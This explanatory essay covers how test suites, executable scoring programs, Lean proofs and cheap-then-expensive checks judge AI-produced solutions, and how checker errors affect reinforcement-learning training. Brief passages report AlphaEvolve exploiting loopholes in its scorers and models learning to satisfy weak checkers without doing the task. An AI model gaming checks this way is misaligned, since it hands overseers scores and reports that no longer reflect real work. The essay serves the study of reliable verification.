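A program has to pass every test in a suite, so adding a test can only make the suite stricter. Some wrong programs that used to pass may now fail, but so may some correct ones. The new test can't create a false accept or correct a false reject, because any program that failed before will still fail.

The survival formula also applies to correct programs. Suppose each test has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, perhaps because it requires a particular error message, and that these mistakes are independent. The program then passes all k tests with probability 0.999^k.

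| Number of tests | Program wrong on 1% of inputs passes | Right program passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 459 | 1% | 63% |

With 459 tests, the suite rejects nearly every incorrect program but also more than a third of the correct ones. Mistakes in real tests aren't independent, which may make these results better or worse. If a hundred tests all use the name `get_annotation`, they reject the same correct patches as one such test would, but that one test already rejects every patch that uses another name.

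Requiring patches to resemble the developers' would make false rejects even more common. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of the 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct differed in code from the developers' version. Some changed a different part of the program.

Some of the tests added in SWE-ABS could reject correct patches because they depended on details of the developers' patch. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-5 find and rewrite such tests, then write correct variations of the patch and loosen any test that rejected one. When they inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand, they found that 53 tasks still had tests tied to the developers' patch. They call this a false reject rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks with a faulty test. The share of correct patches that the tests rejected could be higher or lower.

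The researchers corrected those tests before calculating their main results. Without the 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches instead of 2,184, and the average score falls by 11.2 points instead of 14.6. Nearly a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose tests needed repair. Readers who doubt the repairs can use the lower figures, which are still far above what the original tests found.

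In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks, had AI agents write a test suite for each task, and ran the suites on all the patches. Here are the results for three of the models behind the agents.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
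| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected the most wrong patches but accepted only half of the right ones. On one group of tasks, they rejected 97% of the wrong patches and accepted 34% of the right ones. Claude Opus 5's suites were almost as good at rejecting wrong patches and accepted many more right ones. If half of all candidates were right and, in the worst case, every wrong patch that the suites didn't reject had passed, about 83% of the patches that passed Claude Opus 5's suites would be right, compared with 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Better-chosen tests can therefore reduce false rejects without letting many more wrong patches through.

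Lu and colleagues counted a test suite as fully successful if it failed on the original code, passed with the developers' patch, and judged every other patch correctly. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved this in only 9.2% of tasks. Its suites met the first two conditions in 59.3% of tasks, so checking them against only the original code and the developers' patch would have missed most of the faulty ones.

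One of GPT-5.6 Sol's suites made both kinds of error. The task concerned Caddy, a web server that wouldn't start if its settings listed more than one default address. The suite didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the benchmark's official tests reject for getting the order wrong. It also checked for an error message when the list was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

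The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses either. Lu and colleagues label a patch right or wrong according to the official tests. They removed tasks whose tests seemed weak or too tied to one solution, but some of the suite's "errors" may still be disagreements about what the task requires. More tests can't settle those disagreements. Someone has to decide whether the order matters and put that decision in the description, so that solvers and testers work to the same requirement.

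## Programs that judge any candidate, and machine-checked proofs

People could dispute the order of Caddy's addresses because nobody had written down whether it mattered. For some tasks, people can write down everything that makes a candidate acceptable, precisely enough for a computer to apply. An *executable checker* is a program that uses such rules to judge or score any candidate, without a stored answer. A simple example is a program that checks the 27 rows, columns and boxes of a Sudoku grid.

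Someone has to solve a problem before anyone can write its answer key, but an executable checker needs only a definition of a solution, so it also works for problems that nobody has solved. Wei's example is packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Nobody knows the smallest size, so nobody can write an answer key yet, but a short program can measure any packing that someone proposes.

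### Scoring a hexagon packing

*DeltaEvolve* (2026) and *ImprovEvolve* (2026), two papers on AI systems that search for better programs, both use the 11-hexagon problem as a test and set out its rules. A candidate is again a list of 33 numbers, with a centre (x, y) and an angle of rotation θ for each small hexagon. A scoring program can process the list in four steps:

1. Calculate the corners. A small hexagon's six corners are 60° apart and at distance 1 from its centre, so corner k is at (x + cos(θ + 60°k), y + sin(θ + 60°k)).
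2. Test all 55 pairs of small hexagons for overlap, and reject the packing if any pair overlaps.
3. Find the smallest large hexagon that contains all 66 corners.
4. Return its side length, or 1 divided by the side length if a higher score should mean a better packing.

For the second step, *DeltaEvolve* uses the separating axis theorem. If two shapes without dents don't overlap, there is a line on which their shadows don't overlap either. For polygons, the program only has to try lines at right angles to a side. A regular hexagon's sides run in three directions, so there are six lines to try for each pair and 330 in total.

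Suppose two flat-topped hexagons are centred at (0, 0) and (0, 1.73). On a vertical line, the first one's shadow runs from −0.8660 to 0.8660 and the second one's from 0.8640 to 2.5960, so they overlap by about 0.002. The shadows on the other lines overlap by much more, so the program rejects the packing. If the second hexagon moves up to (0, 1.7321), the vertical shadows separate and the pair passes.

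The third step needs only one formula. *ImprovEvolve* specifies that the large hexagon has a flat top and is centred at (0, 0). Its side length L must then be at least

$$L = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\,\max\,\lvert x\cos\varphi + y\sin\varphi\rvert$$

where the maximum is over all 66 corners (x, y) and the angles φ = 30°, 90° and 150°, which are at right angles to the large hexagon's sides. The program calculates L itself, so it doesn't matter what size the solver claims to have achieved.

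### Proposing, scoring and keeping

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that improved the record for 11 hexagons, depends on scoring programs like this one. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user supplies the scoring program and a first attempt at a solution, which can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects an earlier program from its database, along with some others for inspiration.
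2. It shows them to a language model with their scores, and asks for changes that would improve the selected program.
3. It makes the changes and runs the scoring program on the result.
4. It stores the new program and its score, so that later rounds can build on it.

The language model doesn't have to be right often, because a bad suggestion gets a low score. For packings, the database holds search programs rather than the 33 numbers themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best packing so far. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that one request to the language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates. This is practical only because scoring each candidate takes little work.

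AlphaEvolve packed 11 small hexagons into a large hexagon with a side of 3.931, down from 3.943, and 12 into one with a side of 3.942, down from 4.0. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

Their best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than using Strassen's method twice. For 56 years, nobody had found a better method that works for ordinary numbers and extends to larger matrices. The new method uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, even if the matrices don't.

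A program can check this method for all matrices at once. The method forms 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of A's 16 entries by a weighted sum of B's 16 entries. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the 48 products. Multiplying everything out gives one coefficient for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer, or 16³ = 4,096 in all. Each coefficient must be 1 if the product of those entries of A and B is one of the terms in that entry of the answer, and 0 if it isn't. If all 4,096 are right, the method works for every pair of matrices. Multiplying a few thousand example matrices would take a similar amount of work and prove less.

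The scoring program also affects how well the search works. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Scoring each arrangement by the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful. If the score were the number of touching pairs, a near miss would score no better than a wild guess.

Other researchers have since built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. Such comparisons are easy to make because anyone can run the same scoring program on both systems' answers.

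Estimates of the preparation time differ widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up each of their 67 problems in a few hours or less. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The estimates probably differ because most of the 67 problems came from published mathematics, where someone had already defined what to measure. The experts in the other study often discovered what they wanted only after seeing the first results.

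### Tolerances and other loopholes

Like a program that checks matrix products, a program that scores packings has to allow for small rounding errors. Two hexagons that touch exactly can appear to overlap by about 10^−16, so without a tolerance the program would reject some correct packings. But a tolerance also makes it accept packings whose hexagons really do overlap, if the overlap is small enough. For example, a tolerance of 0.01 would let through the pair that overlaps by 0.002.

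Whether such a false accept matters depends on the size of the improvement. If no pair of small hexagons overlaps by more than ε, moving them slightly outwards removes all the overlaps and adds at most about 1.7ε to the large hexagon's side. A tolerance of one millionth can therefore allow an error of about 0.0000017, which is negligible next to AlphaEvolve's improvement of 0.012. A tolerance of 0.01 could allow an error of 0.017, more than the whole improvement. AlphaEvolve's improvement on a problem posed by Paul Erdős was much smaller. It lowered the best known bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, so an error of a few millionths could account for all of the improvement.

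Exact arithmetic avoids the problem. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded the weights to whole or half numbers before checking them, so the check had no rounding error. They did something similar for the *kissing number*, the largest number of balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, but AlphaEvolve raised the largest number achieved from 592 to 593.

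The certificate for the 593 balls is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The distance between any two of them is greater than the distance of any point from the origin. In the triangle formed by the origin and two of the points, the side between the points is the longest, so the angle at the origin is at least 60°. Balls placed in these directions around a central ball don't overlap, because they need only 60° between them. The checker has to compare 175,528 pairwise distances, but it can use squared distances, which are whole numbers, so it needs no tolerance for rounding error.

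A scoring program can also have gaps unrelated to rounding. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions. One cause was testing a condition at finitely many points when it had to hold at infinitely many. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4) passes because it is zero at 0.3 and 0.4 and positive at the other test points, but it is −0.0025 at 0.35.

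Few functions chosen at random would break the rule only between the test points. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates is much more likely to find one if breaking the rule improves the score. A checker that is good enough for ten candidates from a person can therefore be useless for ten million from a program.

### Trusted code and simulators

Sometimes the rules for a correct result don't fit in a few lines, but a slow, correct program already exists. A checker can then compare a candidate's results with those of this *reference implementation*, as EvalPlus did with its reference solutions. This is a common way to test fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI.

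Novikov and colleagues used this method when AlphaEvolve tried to speed up FlashAttention, a program for one of the main calculations in language models. The checker ran the original code and each modified version on random inputs and compared the results. The final version was 32% faster, and AlphaEvolve also made the code that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs 15% faster. Human experts then checked only the final version, a slower process, and confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

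Each comparison takes as long as running the slow program. It also needs a tolerance, because fast GPU code often changes the order of additions, so correct results can differ slightly from the reference. A computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 usually gets 0.6000000000000001, but it gets 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. Random inputs can also miss whole classes of errors. Suppose the fast code processes numbers in blocks of 64 and mishandles an incomplete block at the end. If every test input has 1,024 numbers, every block is full, and the code will pass any number of tests.

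Developers can also limit what the candidate can change. In another project, AlphaEvolve could choose only how to divide large matrices into pieces for multiplication, while the code that multiplies them stayed the same. A bad choice could make the calculation slow but not wrong, so the checker only had to measure how long it took on real chips. With AlphaEvolve's choices, the multiplication ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's engineers had written.

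Google's data centres needed a *simulator*, a program that imitates part of the world, because trying thousands of candidates on working machines would have been slow and risky. The task was to choose a machine for each new computing job. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processors are idle, nobody can use those processors. AlphaEvolve found a formula that uses only c, the share of a machine's free processors that the job needs, and m, the share of its free memory:

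$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. For example, if a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 20 processors and 8 gigabytes free has c = 0.1 and m = 1, and scores −11.2. The first machine is the better choice because the job would use up all the free memory on the second and leave 18 of its processors idle.

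The simulator replayed records of past jobs, so its results hold only if future jobs are similar. A formula could do well in the simulator and badly in practice if, for example, a new kind of job that needs a lot of memory became common. Novikov and colleagues therefore tested the formula on recent records that the search hadn't used. Google then introduced it in all its data centres, where measurements matched the simulator's results. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Nobody has a simulator good enough to replace the trial of Wei's diet of bison and broccoli. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks which require experiments by hand are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

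### Proofs that a computer can check

A scoring program can measure one packing, but many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this difficulty with *Kakeya sets*. Take all points with three coordinates, where each coordinate is a remainder after division by a prime p. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small it can be. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

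$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points for every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points, and a program can count them. But it can't count them for every such prime, because there are infinitely many.

The researchers asked Deep Think, another Google system, to find formulas for the sizes of such sets and prove them. They compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence in the proofs. To be certain, they had a third system, AlphaProof, rewrite one proof in Lean.

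Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement of a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every inference. For example, to prove that the square of an even number n is even, one writes n as 2k, calculates that n² = 4k², and rewrites this as 2(2k²). The kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from a definition, an earlier theorem or one of a few rules of logic.

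People rarely write out every small step themselves. Helper programs or AI models do it for them, and it doesn't matter how complicated or unreliable these are, because the kernel checks what they produce. *Trusting the Verifier*, a slide by the maintainers of TPTP, a library of problems for proof programs, says that "A weak trusted system is more trusted". A program that can take only small steps is easier to get right than one that can take large ones. The slide also recommends having several systems check each other's work, and programmers have written independent kernels for Lean.

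The formal proof is a certificate, so a reader who trusts the kernel can accept the theorem without following the proof. The reader should still have Lean list the theorem's assumptions, because Lean lets users add their own assumptions or leave a gap in a proof to fill later. A theorem that depends on either isn't fully proved.

The preparation can be a lot of work. Someone has to write the statement formally, with every definition it uses, and then the proof has to be written out in far more detail than mathematicians are used to. Lean's library, mathlib, contains a lot of mathematics, but not everything. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the Lean step was possible only because the proof was simple enough and mathlib contained everything it needed. The proof for four coordinates involved more advanced mathematics and AlphaProof couldn't handle it, so the researchers checked it by hand.

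More recent systems can formalise much harder proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

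The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the formal statement expresses what its writer meant. Take the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved. It says that however far one counts, there are always larger primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 13. Here are two attempts to write it in Lean:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
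∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

The first version states the twin prime conjecture correctly. It reads "for every natural number n there is a p such that p is greater than n, p is prime and p + 2 is prime". The second has "→" (if … then) in place of the first "∧" (and), so it reads "there is a p such that *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime". This is trivially true because p = 0 is never greater than n, so the "if" condition fails and the implication holds whether or not p and p + 2 are prime. Lean will accept this one-line proof, which is valid but proves a statement that has nothing to do with twin primes.

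Definitions can cause similar mistakes. In Lean, 1/0 equals 0, and so does 3 − 5 if the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. Assumptions can also contradict each other. A theorem about all functions that are both periodic and always increasing is easy to prove, whatever it claims, because no such functions exist.

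Such mistakes are common even in statements that researchers use to test AI systems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), by Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, examined miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 competition and textbook problems in formal languages. It reported that the formal and ordinary-language versions differed for more than half of the problems. That count includes simplifications as well as errors, so it doesn't mean half of the formal proofs were worthless. But these are short problems about school mathematics, while statements in current research often need new definitions, each of which can contain a mistake.

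A careful reader can look for these mistakes without working through the proof. They can read the statement and its definitions, try them on small cases with known answers, and look for a suspiciously easy proof. An AI system can help by trying to prove that the assumptions contradict each other. These checks are usually much less work than checking a long proof, but the reader has to know the subject well enough to notice that a statement is slightly wrong.

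### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in theoretical computer science. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, so someone has to read the arguments for the rest.

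A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI's own audit found the sign error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Lean is good at catching mistakes like this, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before.

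Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said soon after the release that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Infobae later reported that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts with flaws that had invalidated their conclusions.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This is good scientific practice, and it would help readers judge the unchecked proofs. Suppose the model produced a correct proof for 400 of the 4,000 problems and a wrong but convincing one for the other 3,600. If reviewers missed the mistake in 5% of the wrong proofs, they would accept 180 of them, and nearly a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If the model had instead returned no proof for most of the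 problems it couldn't solve, there would be far fewer wrong proofs to miss. For results with a Lean proof, the number of failures hardly matters, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs however many there are, and the remaining risk is that the formal statement is wrong.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes. OpenAI had already faced this problem with ten results it published with Lean proofs around the beginning of August. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Only people who knew those papers could notice this.

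It also doesn't help readers who want to understand why a result is true. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of their favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", but Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

Even deciding what to read takes time, since the list of summaries alone is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have first announced the results that had Lean proofs. Specialists could then have started by examining the formal statements and what was new, and relied on Lean's kernel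 to catch sign errors.

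## When preparation repays its cost, and what cheap checking does for AI training

Someone has to state a theorem in Lean before the kernel can check a proof of it, and someone has to write an answer key or a test suite before it can be used to check any candidate solution. This work is worth the effort only if there are enough candidates to check afterwards.

### The break-even point

Suppose that preparation costs P and lowers the cost of one check from c₀ to c₁. Checking n candidates then costs P + nc₁, compared with nc₀ without preparation. Preparation saves work if

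$$n > \frac{P}{c_0 - c_1}$$

For example, a programmer spends ten hours writing tests, and each half-minute test run then replaces a 30-minute reading of the code. This saves 29.5 minutes per candidate program, so the tests save time overall from the 21st candidate onward (600/29.5 ≈ 20.3). If the programmer expects only three candidates, reading them would take less time. A teacher who checks one program from each of 300 students would save about 137 hours, after subtracting the ten hours spent writing the tests.

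The formula assumes that the two checks are equally accurate. If they aren't, the time lost to the extra mistakes should be added to c₁. Suppose one candidate in 50 is a wrong program that passes the tests but that a reader would have caught, and each one causes five hours of repairs. This adds an average of 6 minutes per candidate and moves the break-even point from 21 candidates to 26. If it happens with one candidate in ten, it adds 30 minutes, and the tests never save enough time to make up for preparing them.

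AI companies now buy this kind of preparation in bulk. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers about training tasks. Each task consists of an instruction and a program or model that grades the result. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. Many tasks also need simulated software for the model to work in. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a product as complex as Slack at around $300,000.

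Buyers and sellers spread these costs across tasks, models and customers. One simulated program can support hundreds of tasks, so a $20,000 website copy with 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each task. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, laboratories buy a website copy once and reuse it for later models. Suppliers can also sell the same task to several laboratories. Two suppliers told Barber and Denain that a buyer who wants a task exclusively pays four to five times as much.

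If an expert who earns $100 an hour needs half an hour to judge an attempt, a $1,000 task with an automatic grader pays for itself after about 20 attempts. Training involves many more. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task. The estimate seems to be a forecast. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicted that spending would reach a few thousand dollars per task within a year, as attempts grew from about 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the price it uses, $15 per million tokens, a 500,000-token attempt costs $7.50, so $2,400 pays for 320 attempts. Mechanize has an interest in high estimates, but even a tenth as many attempts would repay the $1,000.

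The formula is less useful for unsolved problems. For each of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, someone wrote a separate program that can recognise a solution. Most of the project's money goes to the mathematicians who do this work, and Epoch AI sells access to the programs to help fund more. Such a problem may never attract enough candidate solutions for its checker to save as many hours as it took to write, but one correct solution could be worth far more than those hours.

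### A cheap check before a dear one

Another way to save work is to use a laborious check only where an easier one leaves doubt. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, studied when this is safe. Their easier check gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. Candidates with very low scores are rejected, those with very high scores are accepted, and the laborious check decides the rest.

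The best thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the score w is the true probability that a candidate is right, and that a false accept is as bad as running ten expensive checks and a false reject as bad as running five. Accepting a candidate then has an expected loss of 10(1 − w) checks, which is less than one check if w is above 0.9. Rejecting it has an expected loss of 5w checks, which is less than one check if w is below 0.2. Candidates between 0.2 and 0.9 should therefore get the expensive check.

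Real scores aren't exact probabilities, so the method adjusts its thresholds as it goes. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the expensive check. Otherwise, a cheap checker that started giving bad candidates high scores could keep accepting them unnoticed.

In their Sudoku experiment, one language model filled in a grid one digit at a time. A second model estimated the probability that each digit was right, which was the low-effort check. The high-effort check was a program that compared the digit with the solution.

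| Method | Puzzles solved | Dear checks per puzzle | Cheap checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear checks only | 44.2% | 5.32 | none |
| Both, aiming for 1% errors | 43.1% | 2.87 | 5.19 |
| Both, aiming for 10% errors | 39.0% | 1.24 | 5.18 |
| Cheap checks only | 33.6% | none | 6.00 |

With the stricter target, the method used 46% fewer expensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. But it needed 5.19 cheap checks to avoid 2.45 expensive ones, so it saves money only if a cheap check costs less than about 47% of an expensive one. In this experiment the cheap check surely cost more than that, because it ran a language model, while the "expensive" check only compared a digit with a stored solution. The grids also had only four rows and four columns. The results show how many expensive checks the method can avoid, which would save money if each one took, say, an hour of an expert's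 time.

The method saves less when the low-resource checker gives less certain results. On the hardest problems from the MATH collection, the method reached 60% accuracy with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, while using only resource-intensive checks reached 63.5% with 2.8. The low-resource checker's scores for right and wrong answers overlapped much more on these problems than on easy ones.

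Checking each digit also stops the solver from building on a mistake. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, calculate how much this can help in an extreme case. A generator writes D random digits, each 0 or 1, and the only right answer is all zeros. If the checker tests only complete answers, the generator has to write D × 2^D digits on average. If the checker tests every digit immediately, the generator needs an average of two tries per digit, or 2D digits. For D = 20, that is 40 digits instead of about 21 million.

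To do this, the checker has to determine whether an unfinished answer can still become a right one. The Sudoku program could do so because it had the solution. Without the solution, deciding whether a partly filled grid can be completed is the Sudoku problem itself.

### Training on answers that pass

The largest users of cheap checks are the programs that train AI models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model learns from a checker's verdicts on its own answers. A common version works like this:

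1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The model then moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Gupta and Joshi give the formula for the comparison in step 3, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

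$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and G is the number of answers in the group. If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer gets a value of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to produce the two that passed.

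If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every value is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. One interviewee also suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

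The method needs a huge number of checked answers, though it needs no worked solutions for the model to imitate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of checker errors, trained a small model on 10,239 programming problems with eight answers to each, so going through the problems once took 81,912 checks. A person who needed half an hour per check would take about 41,000 hours, or some 20 working years. At this scale, nearly any preparation that lets a computer do the checking saves more time than it takes.

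### What checker errors do to training

Training can tolerate errors that would ruin a checker's usefulness for picking out right answers. If the checker accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, right answers earn t on average and wrong ones earn f. Since the training program looks only at differences within a group, what matters is

$$J = t - f$$

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. A checker that accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones has a J of 0.9, however rarely the solver is right. On average, a right answer still receives ten times as much reward as a wrong one.

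*Rate or Fate?* tested this by deliberately corrupting verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model learned when J was positive, learned nothing at 0 and got worse below 0. But J didn't fully determine the result. With J at 0.3, the trained model solved 16.0% of the test problems when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% after training with correct verdicts.

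Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems and reversed every test result for a randomly chosen share of the groups. They then used correct tests to score the model on 90 other problems, where the score is roughly the share of tests passed. When the training results were all correct, the score rose from 0.49 before training to an average of 0.890 late in training. Reversing the results for up to 20% of groups lowered that average by less than one percentage point, and reversing them for 30% lowered it by two points. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially.

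A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. If this happens with probability p, the average push is 1 − 2p times as strong as with correct verdicts, which is 60% at p = 0.2 and zero at p = 0.5. The measurements are rather uncertain, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than normal training to 1.8 points better. Reversing the results of individual answers seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups.

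Plesner and his colleagues also replaced the tests with AI models that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. They did only one training run with each checker, but the difference between the two scores is large. Even with the weaker checker, the model became much better than it was before training.

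In the experiments with reversed results, the researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors partly cancelled out. But an error in an answer key stays the same every time. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, the wrong answers in the key were ones the model tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

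Models can also learn to satisfy a weak checker without doing the task, so their rewards rise while their real performance stalls or falls. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that checker errors that models can exploit this way do more damage than random ones, even if they are rare at first. They also warn against relying on an error rate measured before training. One checker without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

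False rejects are easier to repair. In one reviewed study, a small AI model rechecked the answers that a rule-based program had rejected. This improved the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Another checker judged answers far more accurately than the usual program, but using it in training added only 0.8 points.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

Wei draws a much broader conclusion from this kind of training. His "verifier's law" makes two claims. The easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. He names five properties that make a task suitable:

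- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Speed*: a check takes a few seconds.
- *Scalability*: many checks can run at the same time.
- *Low noise*: the verdict depends closely on the quality of the solution.
- *Continuous reward*: the checker can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

These help because of how the model is trained. Speed and scalability determine how many answers a model can learn from, and low noise keeps J close to 1. A continuous reward lets a model learn from a group of eight failed attempts if some are closer to success than others.

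Progress on checkable tasks has been fast. According to Epoch AI's announcement of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant for top experts. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score more than tripled in eight months, although many of the tasks turned out to be faulty. Reddy and Karmakar argue in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) that recent gains are concentrated in mathematics, programming and formal proof because these fields have reliable checkers that take little effort to run.

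Higher scores after training don't always come from the checker's feedback, though. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a set of 500 problems from MATH, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other families of models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the problems before. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the review use a Qwen model.

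Wei also cites the history of benchmarks, most of which are easy to check and have been solved. But he says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If nearly all benchmarks are easy to check, their history can't show whether AI would have done worse on tasks that are hard to check. Benchmark makers also tend to choose problems just beyond the reach of current models. The writers of the web research questions, for example, kept only those that AI systems failed. AI is likely to solve such problems within a few years whether or not they are easy to check. A fair test would compare easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks of similar difficulty, with similar effort spent on training for each.

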